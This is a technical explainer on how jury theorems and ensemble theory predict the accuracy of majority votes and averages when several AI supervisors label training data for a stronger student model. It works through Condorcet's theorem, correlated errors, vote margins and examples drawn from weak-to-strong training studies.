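# Jury theorems and ensemble diversity theory applied to combining AI supervisors

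## Labels from several AI supervisors

An AI supervisor is a model that labels or scores examples used to train another model. Because every supervisor makes some mistakes, developers often give the same examples to several supervisors and combine the answers by a vote or an average, hoping that the mistakes will cancel. They can judge when that hope is reasonable using jury theorems, which go back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and the theory of ensembles in statistics and machine learning.

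*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check other models' reasoning about cells one step at a time. A typical question asks whether suppressing the gene ABCF1 in a particular human cell line changes the activity of another gene, ARCN1. The training data include the final answer but not a verdict on each reasoning step, and having experts judge the steps would be far too expensive for the 351,000 chains of reasoning in the training set. The labels came from weaker automatic supervisors instead. A language-model judge marked each step as correct or incorrect three times, with different background material each time. Other models continued the reasoning from that step several times and scored the step by the fraction of continuations that reached the known answer. A majority vote combined these judgments into one label per step, and the checker learned from those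 labels. Three of the votes came from the same judge reading the same step with different background material, so their mistakes are probably correlated.

A panel is a group of supervisors that label the same items, and the student is the model that learns from their labels. A supervisor's competence is its probability of labelling an item correctly, either on average or for a particular kind of item.

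### Weak-to-strong training

The student is usually more capable than its supervisors. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned that situation into an experiment with a single supervisor, as a stand-in for people overseeing AI systems that outperform them. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model (that is, trained it further on one task) with correct labels, and had it label examples it had not seen. They then fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Finally they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well the student could have done. That last result is the ceiling. Their summary measure is the performance gap recovered:

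(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A value of 0 means that the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had been trained on the correct labels. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports accuracies for models that judged whether a proposed answer to a science exam question was correct. A supervisor built on OPT-1.3B, a small language model, was right 69.9% of the time. The student, Qwen-7B, reached 84.1% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 89.8% when trained on the correct ones. The student thus recovered 14.2 of a possible 19.9 points, which gives a value of 0.71.

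Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisor in virtually every setting. Students typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, but usually only about a tenth when the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Better training methods can change those figures a good deal. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for such methods on a preference task with two small models. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, while two researchers tuning earlier methods had recovered 23%. The one method the team tried on a production-scale model gave no gain beyond noise.

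A student that learns to match one supervisor's labels can also learn its mistakes, especially if they are systematic and easy to learn. The main argument for a panel is that if the second and third supervisors make mistakes on different items, the combined label is right more often. But combining labels removes the scattered mistakes and leaves the shared ones, which may well be those with a pattern that a student can learn.

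### Votes and averages

A combiner is a rule that turns several supervisors' outputs into one. The natural combiner is a vote if the supervisors return discrete labels, and a mean if they return scores, such as a probability that the answer is "yes".

Majority voting and averaging can produce different labels from the same evidence. Suppose three supervisors give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. Rounding each probability gives one "yes" and two "no" labels, so the majority label is "no". The mean is 0.57, which rounds to "yes". If the first supervisor's 0.9 is well founded, averaging uses information that voting discards. If the first supervisor is merely overconfident, averaging lets it overrule two better supervisors.

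Many pipelines mix the two kinds of output. In the biology project, Chan and colleagues converted the continuation scores to labels with a cut-off of 0.5 before voting, so a step from which six continuations in ten succeed counts the same as one from which all ten do. The opposite conversion also occurs, but less visibly. The simplest panel method that Cui and colleagues tried has no explicit combiner. The student trains on every supervisor's label, and the losses are added with fixed weights. Because the loss is cross-entropy, which is linear in the label, using equal weights is the same as training on the average label. If two supervisors output "yes" and one outputs "no", the student's target is two-thirds "yes", which preserves the disagreement during training.

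With more than two possible labels, the winner of a vote need not have a majority. Four correct votes out of nine are enough to win if the five wrong ones split three to two. A panel with an odd number of members can also tie. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models choose among three labels, and they tied on roughly one item in a hundred.

### Independence and correlated errors

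Whether mistakes cancel depends on where they fall. Give each supervisor an error indicator for every item: 1 if its label is wrong, 0 if it is right. The errors of two supervisors A and B are independent if knowing one indicator tells you nothing about the other, which means that

P(both wrong) = P(A wrong) × P(B wrong).

The error correlation ρ measures the departure from this. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two indicators across items. Writing a and b for the two error rates,

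ρ = (P(both wrong) − ab) / √(a(1−a) b(1−b)).

The correlation between two supervisors' failures is positive when they tend to fail on the same items and negative when they tend to fail on different ones. If there are only two supervisors, zero correlation means their failures are independent. With three or more, every pair can be uncorrelated even though the failures of the whole panel are not independent. For scores, the error is the score minus the true value, and the correlation between two supervisors' errors has the same meaning.

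Two imaginary supervisors each label 1,000 items, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Each supervisor gets 200 items wrong.

| | Easy items | Hard items | All items | All items, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 648 | 32 | 680 | 640 |
| Only A wrong | 72 | 48 | 120 | 160 |
| Only B wrong | 72 | 48 | 120 | 160 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 72 | 80 | 40 |

Across all items, A and B fail together 80 times, twice as often as expected if their errors were independent. The error correlation is (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25. If A gets an item wrong, the chance that B does too rises from 20% to 40%.

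Within each kind of item, however, the supervisors' errors are unrelated. On the 200 hard items, each supervisor is wrong 60% of the time, so independent errors would give 0.6 × 0.6 × 200 = 72 joint failures, which matches the table. On the 800 easy items, the rate is 10%, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 800 gives the 8 in the table. The errors are conditionally independent given difficulty, meaning that once you know how hard an item is, learning that A was wrong doesn't change the probability that B was. Difficulty is a common cause that makes both supervisors more likely to err on the same items, even though neither influenced the other. Shared training data or a misleading question can have the same effect.

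Whether supervisors' errors are conditionally independent depends on what is held fixed. Two supervisors that both say "yes" too readily will fail together on items whose correct answer is "no", so their errors are correlated overall but may still be independent given the correct answer. Kohli calculated how an independent panel would perform with both the correct label and the item's difficulty held fixed, and found that the real judges' errors were far more correlated than difficulty alone would make them.

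Raw agreement between supervisors is a poor substitute for error correlation, because accurate supervisors agree a great deal by chance. Two independent supervisors that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. At 50% accuracy the figure is 50%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract this chance overlap when they measure how similar two models are. They also point out that when a question has several wrong answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. An error indicator that is 1 for any wrong answer doesn't distinguish this case from one where both models give the same wrong answer. The distinction matters in a vote, because different wrong answers do much less damage than identical ones.

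### Three comparisons

People who report that a panel "works" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

The most lenient test compares the panel with its average member, whose accuracy is what a developer would get on average by choosing a supervisor at random. A harder test compares the panel with its most accurate member. In Kohli's study, nine judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. On items from a collection called MNLI, the judges averaged 67.5% accuracy and the panel scored 72.0%, but the best judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8% alone. The panel's lead over that judge was two items in a thousand, on a test where an arbitrary rule settled eleven ties. On a second collection, SNLI, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%, so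 using that judge alone would have given a developer more accurate labels with a ninth as many queries.

Comparing a panel with its best member is somewhat unfair to the panel. The comparison uses the correct labels to pick the best judge after the fact, which overstates the accuracy of whichever judge happened to do well on those items. Where no one can easily check the answers, no one knows for certain which supervisor is best, so a panel that merely matches its best member may still be worth having.

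The remaining question is whether a student trained on the panel's labels performs better than one trained on a single supervisor's. Cui and colleagues tested this directly by training the same student on labels from three supervisors, separately and together, with an added loss term that reinforces the student's own confident predictions.

| Source of labels | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
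|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 71.7% | 82.8% |
| OPT-1.3B | 69.9% | 84.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.5% | 79.3% |
| All three, losses added | – | 83.1% |

The student trained on the panel's labels beat the 82.1% average of the three single-supervisor students but fell short of the best of them. The shortfall is no larger than the variation between training runs, so this is not good evidence that the panel did harm, but the panel brought no visible gain over the best single supervisor. With five supervisors, the panels' students scored between 85.3% and 86.6%, depending on the combiner, compared with 84.3% for the best single-supervisor student.

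The best student in the table did not learn from the most accurate supervisor. This reversal may be luck, since the students of GPT2-Large and OPT-1.3B did equally well without the extra loss term. But *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a general reason to expect such reversals: a student's error depends on which of its supervisors' mistakes it can inherit. In the paper's simplest example, the labels have an average squared error of 5, split into components of 4 and 1. The student cannot represent one of these components, so it filters out any label error of that kind, but this limitation also adds an unavoidable error of 2. With equally accurate labels, the student's total error is therefore 1 + 2 = 3 if it filters out the large component and 4 + 2 = 6 if it filters out the small one.

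The mathematics is exact only for squared error and for students whose output depends linearly on the labels. Fine-tuned language models are generally not linear in this way. The mathematics still shows how a panel can produce better labels without changing the student, which happens when it removes only errors the student would have ignored anyway. Li and Cai also caution that none of three results for the student implies another: beating the combined labels, beating the best single supervisor, and matching a student trained on correct labels.

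Jury theorems and ensemble theory both apply to the supervisors' labels before any student has learned from them. *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes jury theorems as results about how well groups reach correct decisions. For votes, they concern how likely the majority is to be right, given the supervisors' competence and the dependence between their errors, and whether that probability rises as the panel grows. The decompositions of ensemble error concern averages and other combined scores. They address how far the panel's error falls below the average error of its members and how much of that difference comes from the members' disagreement.

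## Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet wanted to know when people could trust the verdict of an assembly or a court. He never explicitly stated the theorem that now carries his name, as Paroush notes in *Stay away from fair coins* (1998). The economist Duncan Black pieced it together in 1958 from examples in Condorcet's essay of 1785, which scholars had neglected for more than a century. For a panel of supervisors, the theorem has four premises:

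1. Every item has two possible labels, and exactly one of them is correct.
2. Every supervisor is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2.
3. The supervisors' errors are independent, across the whole panel and not merely pair by pair.
4. The panel's label is the one that more than half of its members choose. The number of members, n, is odd, so there are no ties.

It follows that the majority's accuracy rises with each step from one odd panel size to the next, and that it tends to 1 as the panel grows without limit. Under weaker premises, one of these conclusions can hold without the other.

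The number of correct votes has a binomial distribution. The majority is right if at least m = (n+1)/2 votes are right, so its accuracy is

Pₙ = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from m to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k supervisors out of n. With three supervisors and p = 0.7, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784.

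| Competence p | 1 supervisor | 3 supervisors | 9 supervisors | 21 supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.352 | 0.267 | 0.174 |
| 0.55 | 0.550 | 0.575 | 0.621 | 0.679 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.901 | 0.974 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.972 | 0.999 | above 0.9999 |

When competence p is below 1/2, the theorem implies that a larger panel is more likely to be wrong. This can happen on misleading items even if the supervisors are accurate on average. When p is just above 1/2, adding supervisors improves accuracy slowly. A majority vote of 21 supervisors with a competence of 0.55 is still less accurate than one supervisor with a competence of 0.7.

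### Why the two conclusions hold

The second conclusion is easier to prove. The share of supervisors that are right has expected value p, and because the votes are independent its variance is p(1−p)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. This is the law of large numbers at work. The majority can be wrong only if the share falls below 1/2, which means falling more than p − 1/2 short of its expected value. Chebyshev's inequality puts a ceiling on the probability of so large a deviation:

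P(majority wrong) ≤ p(1−p) / (n(p − 1/2)²).

For any fixed p above 1/2, the right-hand side goes to 0 as n grows, but the bound is loose. At p = 0.7 and n = 21, the bound is 25%, while the actual error probability is 2.6%.

For the first conclusion, suppose that a developer adds two supervisors to a panel of n. The label can change only if the old panel split by a single vote and both newcomers vote against its majority. They overturn a correct majority with probability C(n, m) pᵐ(1−p)ᵐ⁻¹ × (1−p)², and a wrong majority with probability C(n, m) pᵐ⁻¹(1−p)ᵐ × p². The second probability minus the first is the change in accuracy:

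Pₙ₊₂ − Pₙ = C(n, m) (p(1−p))ᵐ (2p − 1).

This is positive whenever p is above 1/2. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983), a survey of such results, gives an equivalent recursion. The formula also shows that returns diminish quickly. At p = 0.7, going from one supervisor to three adds 8.4 percentage points, going from seven to nine adds 2.7, and going from 19 to 21 adds 0.6.

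Adding one supervisor to an odd panel of equally competent supervisors does not make the panel more accurate if a coin toss settles ties. With three supervisors, a fourth vote matters only when it turns a 2–1 result into a tie. If each supervisor is independently correct with probability p, the fourth vote ties a correct majority with probability 3p²(1−p)² and a wrong majority with the same probability. The losses and gains cancel, so four supervisors are no more accurate than three.

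### Unequal competence

Supervisors rarely have equal competence, and the theorem's conclusion about the limit holds more widely without that premise than its other conclusion does. *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Owen, Grofman and Feld, 1989) showed that if the panel's average competence stays above 1/2 by at least a fixed amount, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 as the panel grows, even if many members are worse than chance. If the average stays below 1/2 by at least a fixed amount, accuracy tends to 0. If the average is exactly 1/2, a very large panel may be right anywhere from 39% to 61% of the time, depending on the mix of competences.

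The words "by a fixed amount" matter, because it isn't enough for every member to be better than chance. In Paroush's counterexample, the competence of later members gets ever closer to 1/2. One such panel starts with a supervisor that is right 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1, and each later member's odds are the square root of the previous member's, so the next two have odds of 3 to 1 and about 1.7 to 1. The competences are 0.9, 0.75, 0.63, 0.57, 0.53 and onward, all above 1/2. Under independence, odds multiply. Even if everyone else disagrees with the first supervisor, their combined odds approach 9 to 1 but never reach it, so no rule for combining the votes can beat following the first supervisor. Majority voting does far worse, because the near-random votes outnumber the informative ones, and its accuracy falls toward 1/2 as the panel grows.

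Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found the exact dividing line. Leaving aside panels in which nearly every member is infallible or always wrong, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if and only if

(average competence − 1/2) × √n

grows without bound. The expected lead of right votes over wrong ones is proportional to n times the average advantage over chance, while the random variation in that lead grows only like √n. The lead has to outgrow the variation. New members may therefore be closer and closer to guessing, as long as their quality declines slowly enough.

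When supervisors differ in competence, however, adding members can make the majority less accurate. Two supervisors with a competence of 0.9 and one with 0.6 produce a majority that is right 91.8% of the time. If two more supervisors with a competence of 0.6 join them, accuracy falls to 87.7%, although both newcomers are better than chance. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, use this five-member panel to show that a majority can also be less accurate than the panel's best member, who alone would be right 90% of the time. Adding members in order of quality, best first, risks lowering accuracy in this way. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that larger panels are more reliable if the organiser draws each panel afresh and at random. If the pool is large enough, every member is then right with the pool's average probability, and the original theorem applies.

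A small panel with unequal members can even be less accurate than its average member. Owen and colleagues give the example of one infallible voter and two that are right 28% of the time. The average competence is 0.52, but the majority is right only if at least one of the two weak voters is, which has probability 1 − 0.72² = 0.48. P. J. Boland proved in 1989 that this cannot happen if the average competence of a panel of n members is above 1/2 + 1/(2n), as Kanazawa reports in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (1998). The threshold is 0.67 for three supervisors and 0.56 for nine. Kanazawa adds that above the threshold a mixed panel is at least as accurate as a uniform one with the same average. Competences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give a majority accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.784 for three supervisors at 0.7. *A nonasymptotic Condorcet jury theorem* (2000)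 shows that if every member of an odd-sized panel is better than chance, the majority is more accurate than a member picked at random.

All of these finite-panel guarantees compare the majority with the average member, not with the best one.

### More than two labels

When there are several possible labels, majority rule extends naturally to plurality voting, in which the label with the most votes wins. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved a jury theorem for this case. Suppose that voters choose independently among k options, that every voter has the same probability of choosing a given option, and that this probability is higher for the correct option than for each wrong one. Then the correct option is the most likely to win, and its probability of winning tends to 1 as the number of voters grows.

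Competence can therefore be well below 1/2. If the wrong votes spread evenly over the other options, anything above 1/k is enough. However, group accuracy can rise slowly as voters are added. List and Goodin calculated the probability that the correct option wins, counting ties as failures. If each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.4 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, the correct option wins with probability 0.41 for 11 voters, scarcely better than a single voter's 0.40. This rises to 0.61 for 51 voters and 0.97 for 1,001. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is already 0.94 for 51 voters.

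The group's accuracy depends on the gap between the probabilities of the correct answer and its strongest rival. If each voter picks the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong answers with probability 0.3, a group of 51 chooses correctly 67% of the time. In the example where the wrong answers have probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, competence is also 0.4, but the group chooses correctly 61% of the time.

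The theorem fails when each voter is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the correct one. Suppose each supervisor chooses the correct label with probability 0.4, one wrong label with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.15. As votes are added, the vote shares converge to these probabilities by the law of large numbers, so the first wrong label wins. With 1,000 votes, the correct label beats it only about 4% of the time. The votes are still independent in the theorem's sense, but every supervisor has the same bias, and adding votes makes that bias more apparent in the result. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) gives the limits of the probability that the correct option wins, which are 1 if that option is the most likely and 0 if some wrong option is more likely.

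Random samples from one language model on the same prompt satisfy the theorem's independence assumption once the question is fixed. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one, the probability that the vote finds the right answer goes to 0 as votes are added. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of voting with the language model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, voting reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for a single answer built by choosing the most likely word at each step. On a task of classifying chemical reactions, voting raised accuracy from 28.6% to 36.3%. Wrong votes may concentrate on one answer more easily in the chemistry task, because the list of reaction classes is limited while an arithmetic puzzle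 has many possible wrong answers. In both tasks, extra votes can only make the model's most frequent answer more likely to win, which lowers accuracy on questions where that answer is wrong.

### What a vote margin shows

The theorem gives the majority's accuracy before anyone has voted. A developer who has the votes in hand can work out something more specific. Suppose there are two labels again, and h supervisors choose "yes" while a smaller number k choose "no". If "yes" is correct, the probability of exactly these votes is pʰ(1−p)ᵏ. If "no" is correct, it is (1−p)ʰpᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives

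(p/(1−p))ʰ⁻ᵏ.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that "yes" is correct are the odds before the vote multiplied by this ratio. If the odds before the vote are even, the majority is right with probability 1 / (1 + ((1−p)/p)ʰ⁻ᵏ). This probability depends on p and the margin h − k, but not on the size of the panel.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers a panel of 14 advisers, each with a probability p = 0.7 of being right. Before the vote, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the vote then splits 8–6, the odds that the majority is right are (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 to 1, and the chance drops to 84.5%. A 2–0 vote from a panel of two would give the same odds.

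List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a 12–0 vote with a 507–493 vote. If p is known, the nearly even vote is stronger evidence that the majority is right, because its margin is 14 rather than 12. At p = 0.55, the probability that the majority is right is 92% for the first vote and 94% for the second. But a thousand independent supervisors with a competence of 0.55 should cast about 550 correct votes, so a split as close as 507–493 would be very unusual. It would be a good reason to doubt the assumed competence, or the independence, before trusting the 94%.

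List also states two conditions that the simple formula leaves implicit. The first concerns the starting odds. If the correct answer is "yes" for only one item in ten, an 8–6 vote for "yes" at p = 0.7 gives odds of 5.4 to 9 that "yes" is correct, a probability of 38%, so the majority label is more likely wrong than right.

The other condition is that supervisors are equally accurate on both kinds of item. Suppose 14 supervisors say "yes" too readily, so that they are right on 90% of items whose answer is "yes" but only 60% of those whose answer is "no". On average, a true "yes" would get about 13 "yes" votes and a true "no" between five and six. An 8–6 vote for "yes" is therefore strong evidence for "no". If both answers were equally likely before the vote, the odds that "yes" is correct are now (0.9/0.4)⁸ × (0.1/0.6)⁶ = 0.014 to 1, a probability of a little over 1%.

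According to Grofman and colleagues, a larger margin is still better evidence when supervisors differ in accuracy, provided each is better than chance. Otherwise, a larger margin can be worse evidence. In their example, two voters are right 80% of the time and a third is always wrong. A 2–1 majority is right two times in three, while a unanimous vote is never right because it includes the third voter.

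### Disagreement in large panels

A growing panel also disagrees more often, however competent its members are. Sasahara and colleagues count a panel as visibly split if each side has at least two votes. For n independent supervisors, four or more, the probability is

1 − (1−p)ⁿ⁻¹(np + 1 − p) − pⁿ⁻¹(n(1−p) + p).

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one supervisor is right and that at most one is wrong. Both approach zero as n grows, so a split becomes nearly certain for any p below 1. With 20 supervisors and p = 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel splits on about 61% of items.

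This matters if a developer uses disagreement to filter training data. Discarding every item with two or more dissenting votes would remove three-fifths of that panel's labels, almost all of them correct. The vote margin is a much better guide to whether a label is correct than the mere presence of disagreement. The frequency of splits also doesn't show whether a panel is accurate, because exchanging p for 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. Supervisors that are right 10% of the time split exactly as often as supervisors that are right 90% of the time.

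Sasahara and colleagues also compare how fast the probabilities of a split vote and a correct majority approach 1. The chance of a near-unanimous vote shrinks roughly like pⁿ, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly like (4p(1−p))ⁿᐟ². The rates are equal when p² = 4p(1−p), which gives p = 0.8. Below that competence, a split eventually becomes at least as likely as a correct majority, starting with 14 supervisors at p = 0.7 and six at p = 0.6. At p = 0.8 or above, this never happens. Because a panel can be split and still be right, the crossing matters more for how the panel looks to a person reading its votes than for how to label the item.

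All of these figures hold only if p is the competence on the item in question. Developers usually know only an average over many items, and putting that average into the formula can be badly misleading. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, the supervisors' errors are independent on each item, and p is 0.51 on half the items and 0.89 on the other half, for an average of 0.7. If p were 0.7 throughout, a panel of 14 would be right on 93.8% of items. On the mixed set it is right on 76.5%, because voting barely improves accuracy on the harder half.

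## Majority votes when errors are correlated

Condorcet's theorem assumes that supervisors' errors are independent. Correlation between errors changes how much the share of correct votes varies from item to item, but not the average share.

Give each of n supervisors an indicator that is 1 if its label is right and 0 if it is wrong, and suppose that each supervisor is right with probability p. Each indicator then has variance p(1−p). If every pair of supervisors has error correlation ρ, each pair has covariance ρp(1−p). The number of right votes is the sum of the indicators, so its variance is the sum of n variances and n(n−1) covariances, counting each pair in both orders. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of right votes:

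p(1−p)/n × (1 + (n−1)ρ).

Independent votes would have variance p(1−p)/n. The n correlated votes therefore have the same variance as

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. This is the effective number of votes.

| Error correlation ρ | 3 supervisors | 9 supervisors | 21 supervisors | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

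The ceiling exists because a larger panel averages away only part of the variance. The variance can also be written as p(1−p) × (ρ + (1−ρ)/n). As n grows, (1−ρ)/n approaches zero but ρ does not change. If the supervisors are equally competent but the correlation differs between pairs, the average pairwise correlation replaces ρ.

Putting the effective number of votes into Condorcet's formula is not a valid way to calculate the majority's accuracy. The effective number describes the variance of the share of right votes, whereas the majority's accuracy is the probability that this share exceeds one half. Two panels can have the same average share and the same variance but very different majority accuracies. Chebyshev's inequality does use the variance to bound the majority's error rate, but the bound is usually weak. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the upper bound is 53% of items, even for an unlimited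 panel.

### Three supervisors with a known correlation

Three supervisors are enough to show the gap. Suppose that they are exchangeable, meaning that the probability of a pattern of votes depends on how many are right and not on which ones. Let p₂ be the probability that a given pair is right, and p₃ the probability that all three are. A given pair is right without the third supervisor with probability p₂ − p₃, and there are three such pairs, so exactly two supervisors are right with probability 3(p₂ − p₃). Adding p₃ gives the majority's accuracy:

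3p₂ − 2p₃.

The correlation fixes p₂, which equals p² + ρp(1−p). With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.3, that is 0.49 + 0.063 = 0.553. But p₃ can still range from 0.406 to 0.553. It reaches the upper limit if the third supervisor is right whenever the other two are. The lower limit holds because the probability that only one given supervisor is right, p − 2p₂ + p₃, can't be negative.

| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority accuracy |
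|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 34.3% | 44.1% | 18.9% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| ρ = 0.3, lowest p₃ | 40.6% | 44.1% | 0% | 15.3% | 84.7% |
| ρ = 0.3, highest p₃ | 55.3% | 0% | 44.1% | 0.6% | 55.3% |

Both correlated panels have 1.9 effective votes, but one is more accurate than three independent supervisors, and the other is much less accurate than a single supervisor, which would be right 70% of the time.

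The panels differ in how their errors are distributed across items. Two wrong votes are enough to make the majority wrong, so a third does no further damage. The better panel's errors are concentrated on items that all three supervisors get wrong. In the worse panel, all three supervisors are right on some items, where the third right vote is unneeded, and two of the three are wrong on nearly all the others. A developer who knows every supervisor's accuracy and every pairwise correlation therefore still doesn't know whether voting helps. If a sample of correctly labelled items is available, counting how often the majority is right is safer than inferring it from the correlations.

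### The best and worst patterns of errors

In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues worked through all 28 ways to distribute the errors of three classifiers (models that assign labels) that each get six of ten items right. A majority vote of three independent classifiers with that accuracy would be right 64.8% of the time. The table gives the best and worst of the 28 patterns and two in between.

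| All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Error correlation of each pair | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 items | 9 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 9 of 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0.17 | 8 of 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.17 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 4 of 10 |

Three of these patterns have identical accuracies and identical pairwise correlations, but their majorities get eight, six and four items right. A majority vote of three exact copies of one classifier, with a correlation of 1, would get six items right, two more than the worst pattern, whose classifiers are not strongly correlated.

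The highest and lowest possible majority accuracies follow from counting votes. Three classifiers with an accuracy of 0.6 cast 18 right votes and 12 wrong votes on ten items. A majority needs at least two votes, so it can be right on at most nine items and wrong on at most six. For an odd panel of n classifiers with accuracy p, where m = (n+1)/2 votes make a majority, the same argument puts the majority's accuracy between 1 − n(1−p)/m and np/m, with any limit below 0 raised to 0 and any limit above 1 lowered to 1. *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion* (Kuncheva, Whitaker and Shipp, 2003) calls the upper extreme the pattern of success and the lower extreme the pattern of failure, and also relates the limits to pairwise dependence.

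Of the 28 patterns, 12 make the majority more accurate than it would be with independent classifiers, 11 make it exactly as accurate as a single classifier, and 5 make it less accurate than a single classifier. These counts don't give the odds of each outcome because, as Kuncheva and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how often each pattern occurs in practice.

Majority voting works best when errors are negatively correlated. This can beat independence because it spreads correct votes more evenly across items. If supervisors are right more than half the time on average, the majority fails only on items where the share of correct votes falls well below its average, and negative correlation makes those drops smaller. Suppose three supervisors are each right on two-thirds of items and no two err on the same item, which gives each pair an error correlation of −0.5. Exactly two supervisors are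 then right on every item, so the majority is always right.

However, a weak negative correlation does not guarantee that a majority vote is more accurate than a single supervisor. With p = 0.6 and ρ = −0.1, three exchangeable supervisors can all be right on 20.8% of items, with exactly two right on 38.4% and exactly one right on the remaining 40.8%. The majority is then right on 59.2% of items, slightly below the 60% for each supervisor alone.

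Strong negative correlation is impossible in a large panel. The variance of the number of errors can't be negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(n−1), which is −0.125 for nine supervisors. In *A theoretical analysis of the limits of majority voting errors*, Ruta and Gabrys (2002) judged that negatively correlated classifiers are very unlikely in real problems and that their benefits are usually unattainable.

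### When the average covariance vanishes

Since pairwise correlation leaves so much open, theorems about correlated votes need a further assumption. One option is to assume that the correlation becomes negligible as the panel grows, in which case the variance alone is enough. For supervisors of unequal competence, the variance of the share of right votes is approximately

(average variance)/n + average covariance,

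where the average covariance is over pairs of different supervisors. A single vote's variance is at most 1/4, so the first term always vanishes. If the second also vanishes and average competence stays above 1/2 by a fixed amount, Chebyshev's inequality drives the majority's error to zero.

Krishna Ladha proved in 1992 that a majority vote among many voters remains reliable if the average covariance between voters is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extended this result to any rule whose outcome depends only on the average vote, including plurality voting and the mean of numerical estimates. For a majority vote between two labels, the extended result requires that every voter's competence exceed 1/2 by a fixed amount, whichever label is correct, and that the average covariance tend to zero. The covariance is between voters' errors with the correct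 answer held fixed, so two infallible supervisors have zero covariance even though they always agree.

Strong correlation is compatible with these conditions if it stays local. For example, 100 equally competent supervisors might form 20 families of five, where members of a family always vote alike and different families are independent. Each supervisor is perfectly correlated with four of the other 99, so the average correlation is 4/99, or about 0.04, and the effective number of votes is exactly 20. Adding more families drives the average correlation towards zero and the majority's accuracy towards 1. Pivato proves a similar result for social networks in which only neighbours have correlated errors, provided the average number of neighbours grows more slowly than the population. If each new supervisor is instead about as correlated with the whole panel as the existing members are with one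 another, the average covariance doesn't fall and the theorem doesn't apply.

Pivato also remarks that a group can't have too much negative correlation. This is true in his large-population limit, where only the variance matters, but not for small panels, as the example of three supervisors with ρ = −0.1 shows.

### An opinion leader

*Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced two models of dependent votes and proved results on whether the majority becomes more or less reliable as the models' parameters change. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes and generalises the opinion-leader model, in which each supervisor copies a common leader's answer with probability π and otherwise gives its own. The leader's and supervisors' own judgments are independent, and each is right with probability p.

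If the leader is right, each supervisor is right with probability π + (1−π)p. If the leader is wrong, the probability is (1−π)p. The two probabilities differ by π, so the covariance between two supervisors is π²p(1−p), and their error correlation is π². If supervisors each copy the leader 30% of the time, the error correlation between any two of them is only 0.09.

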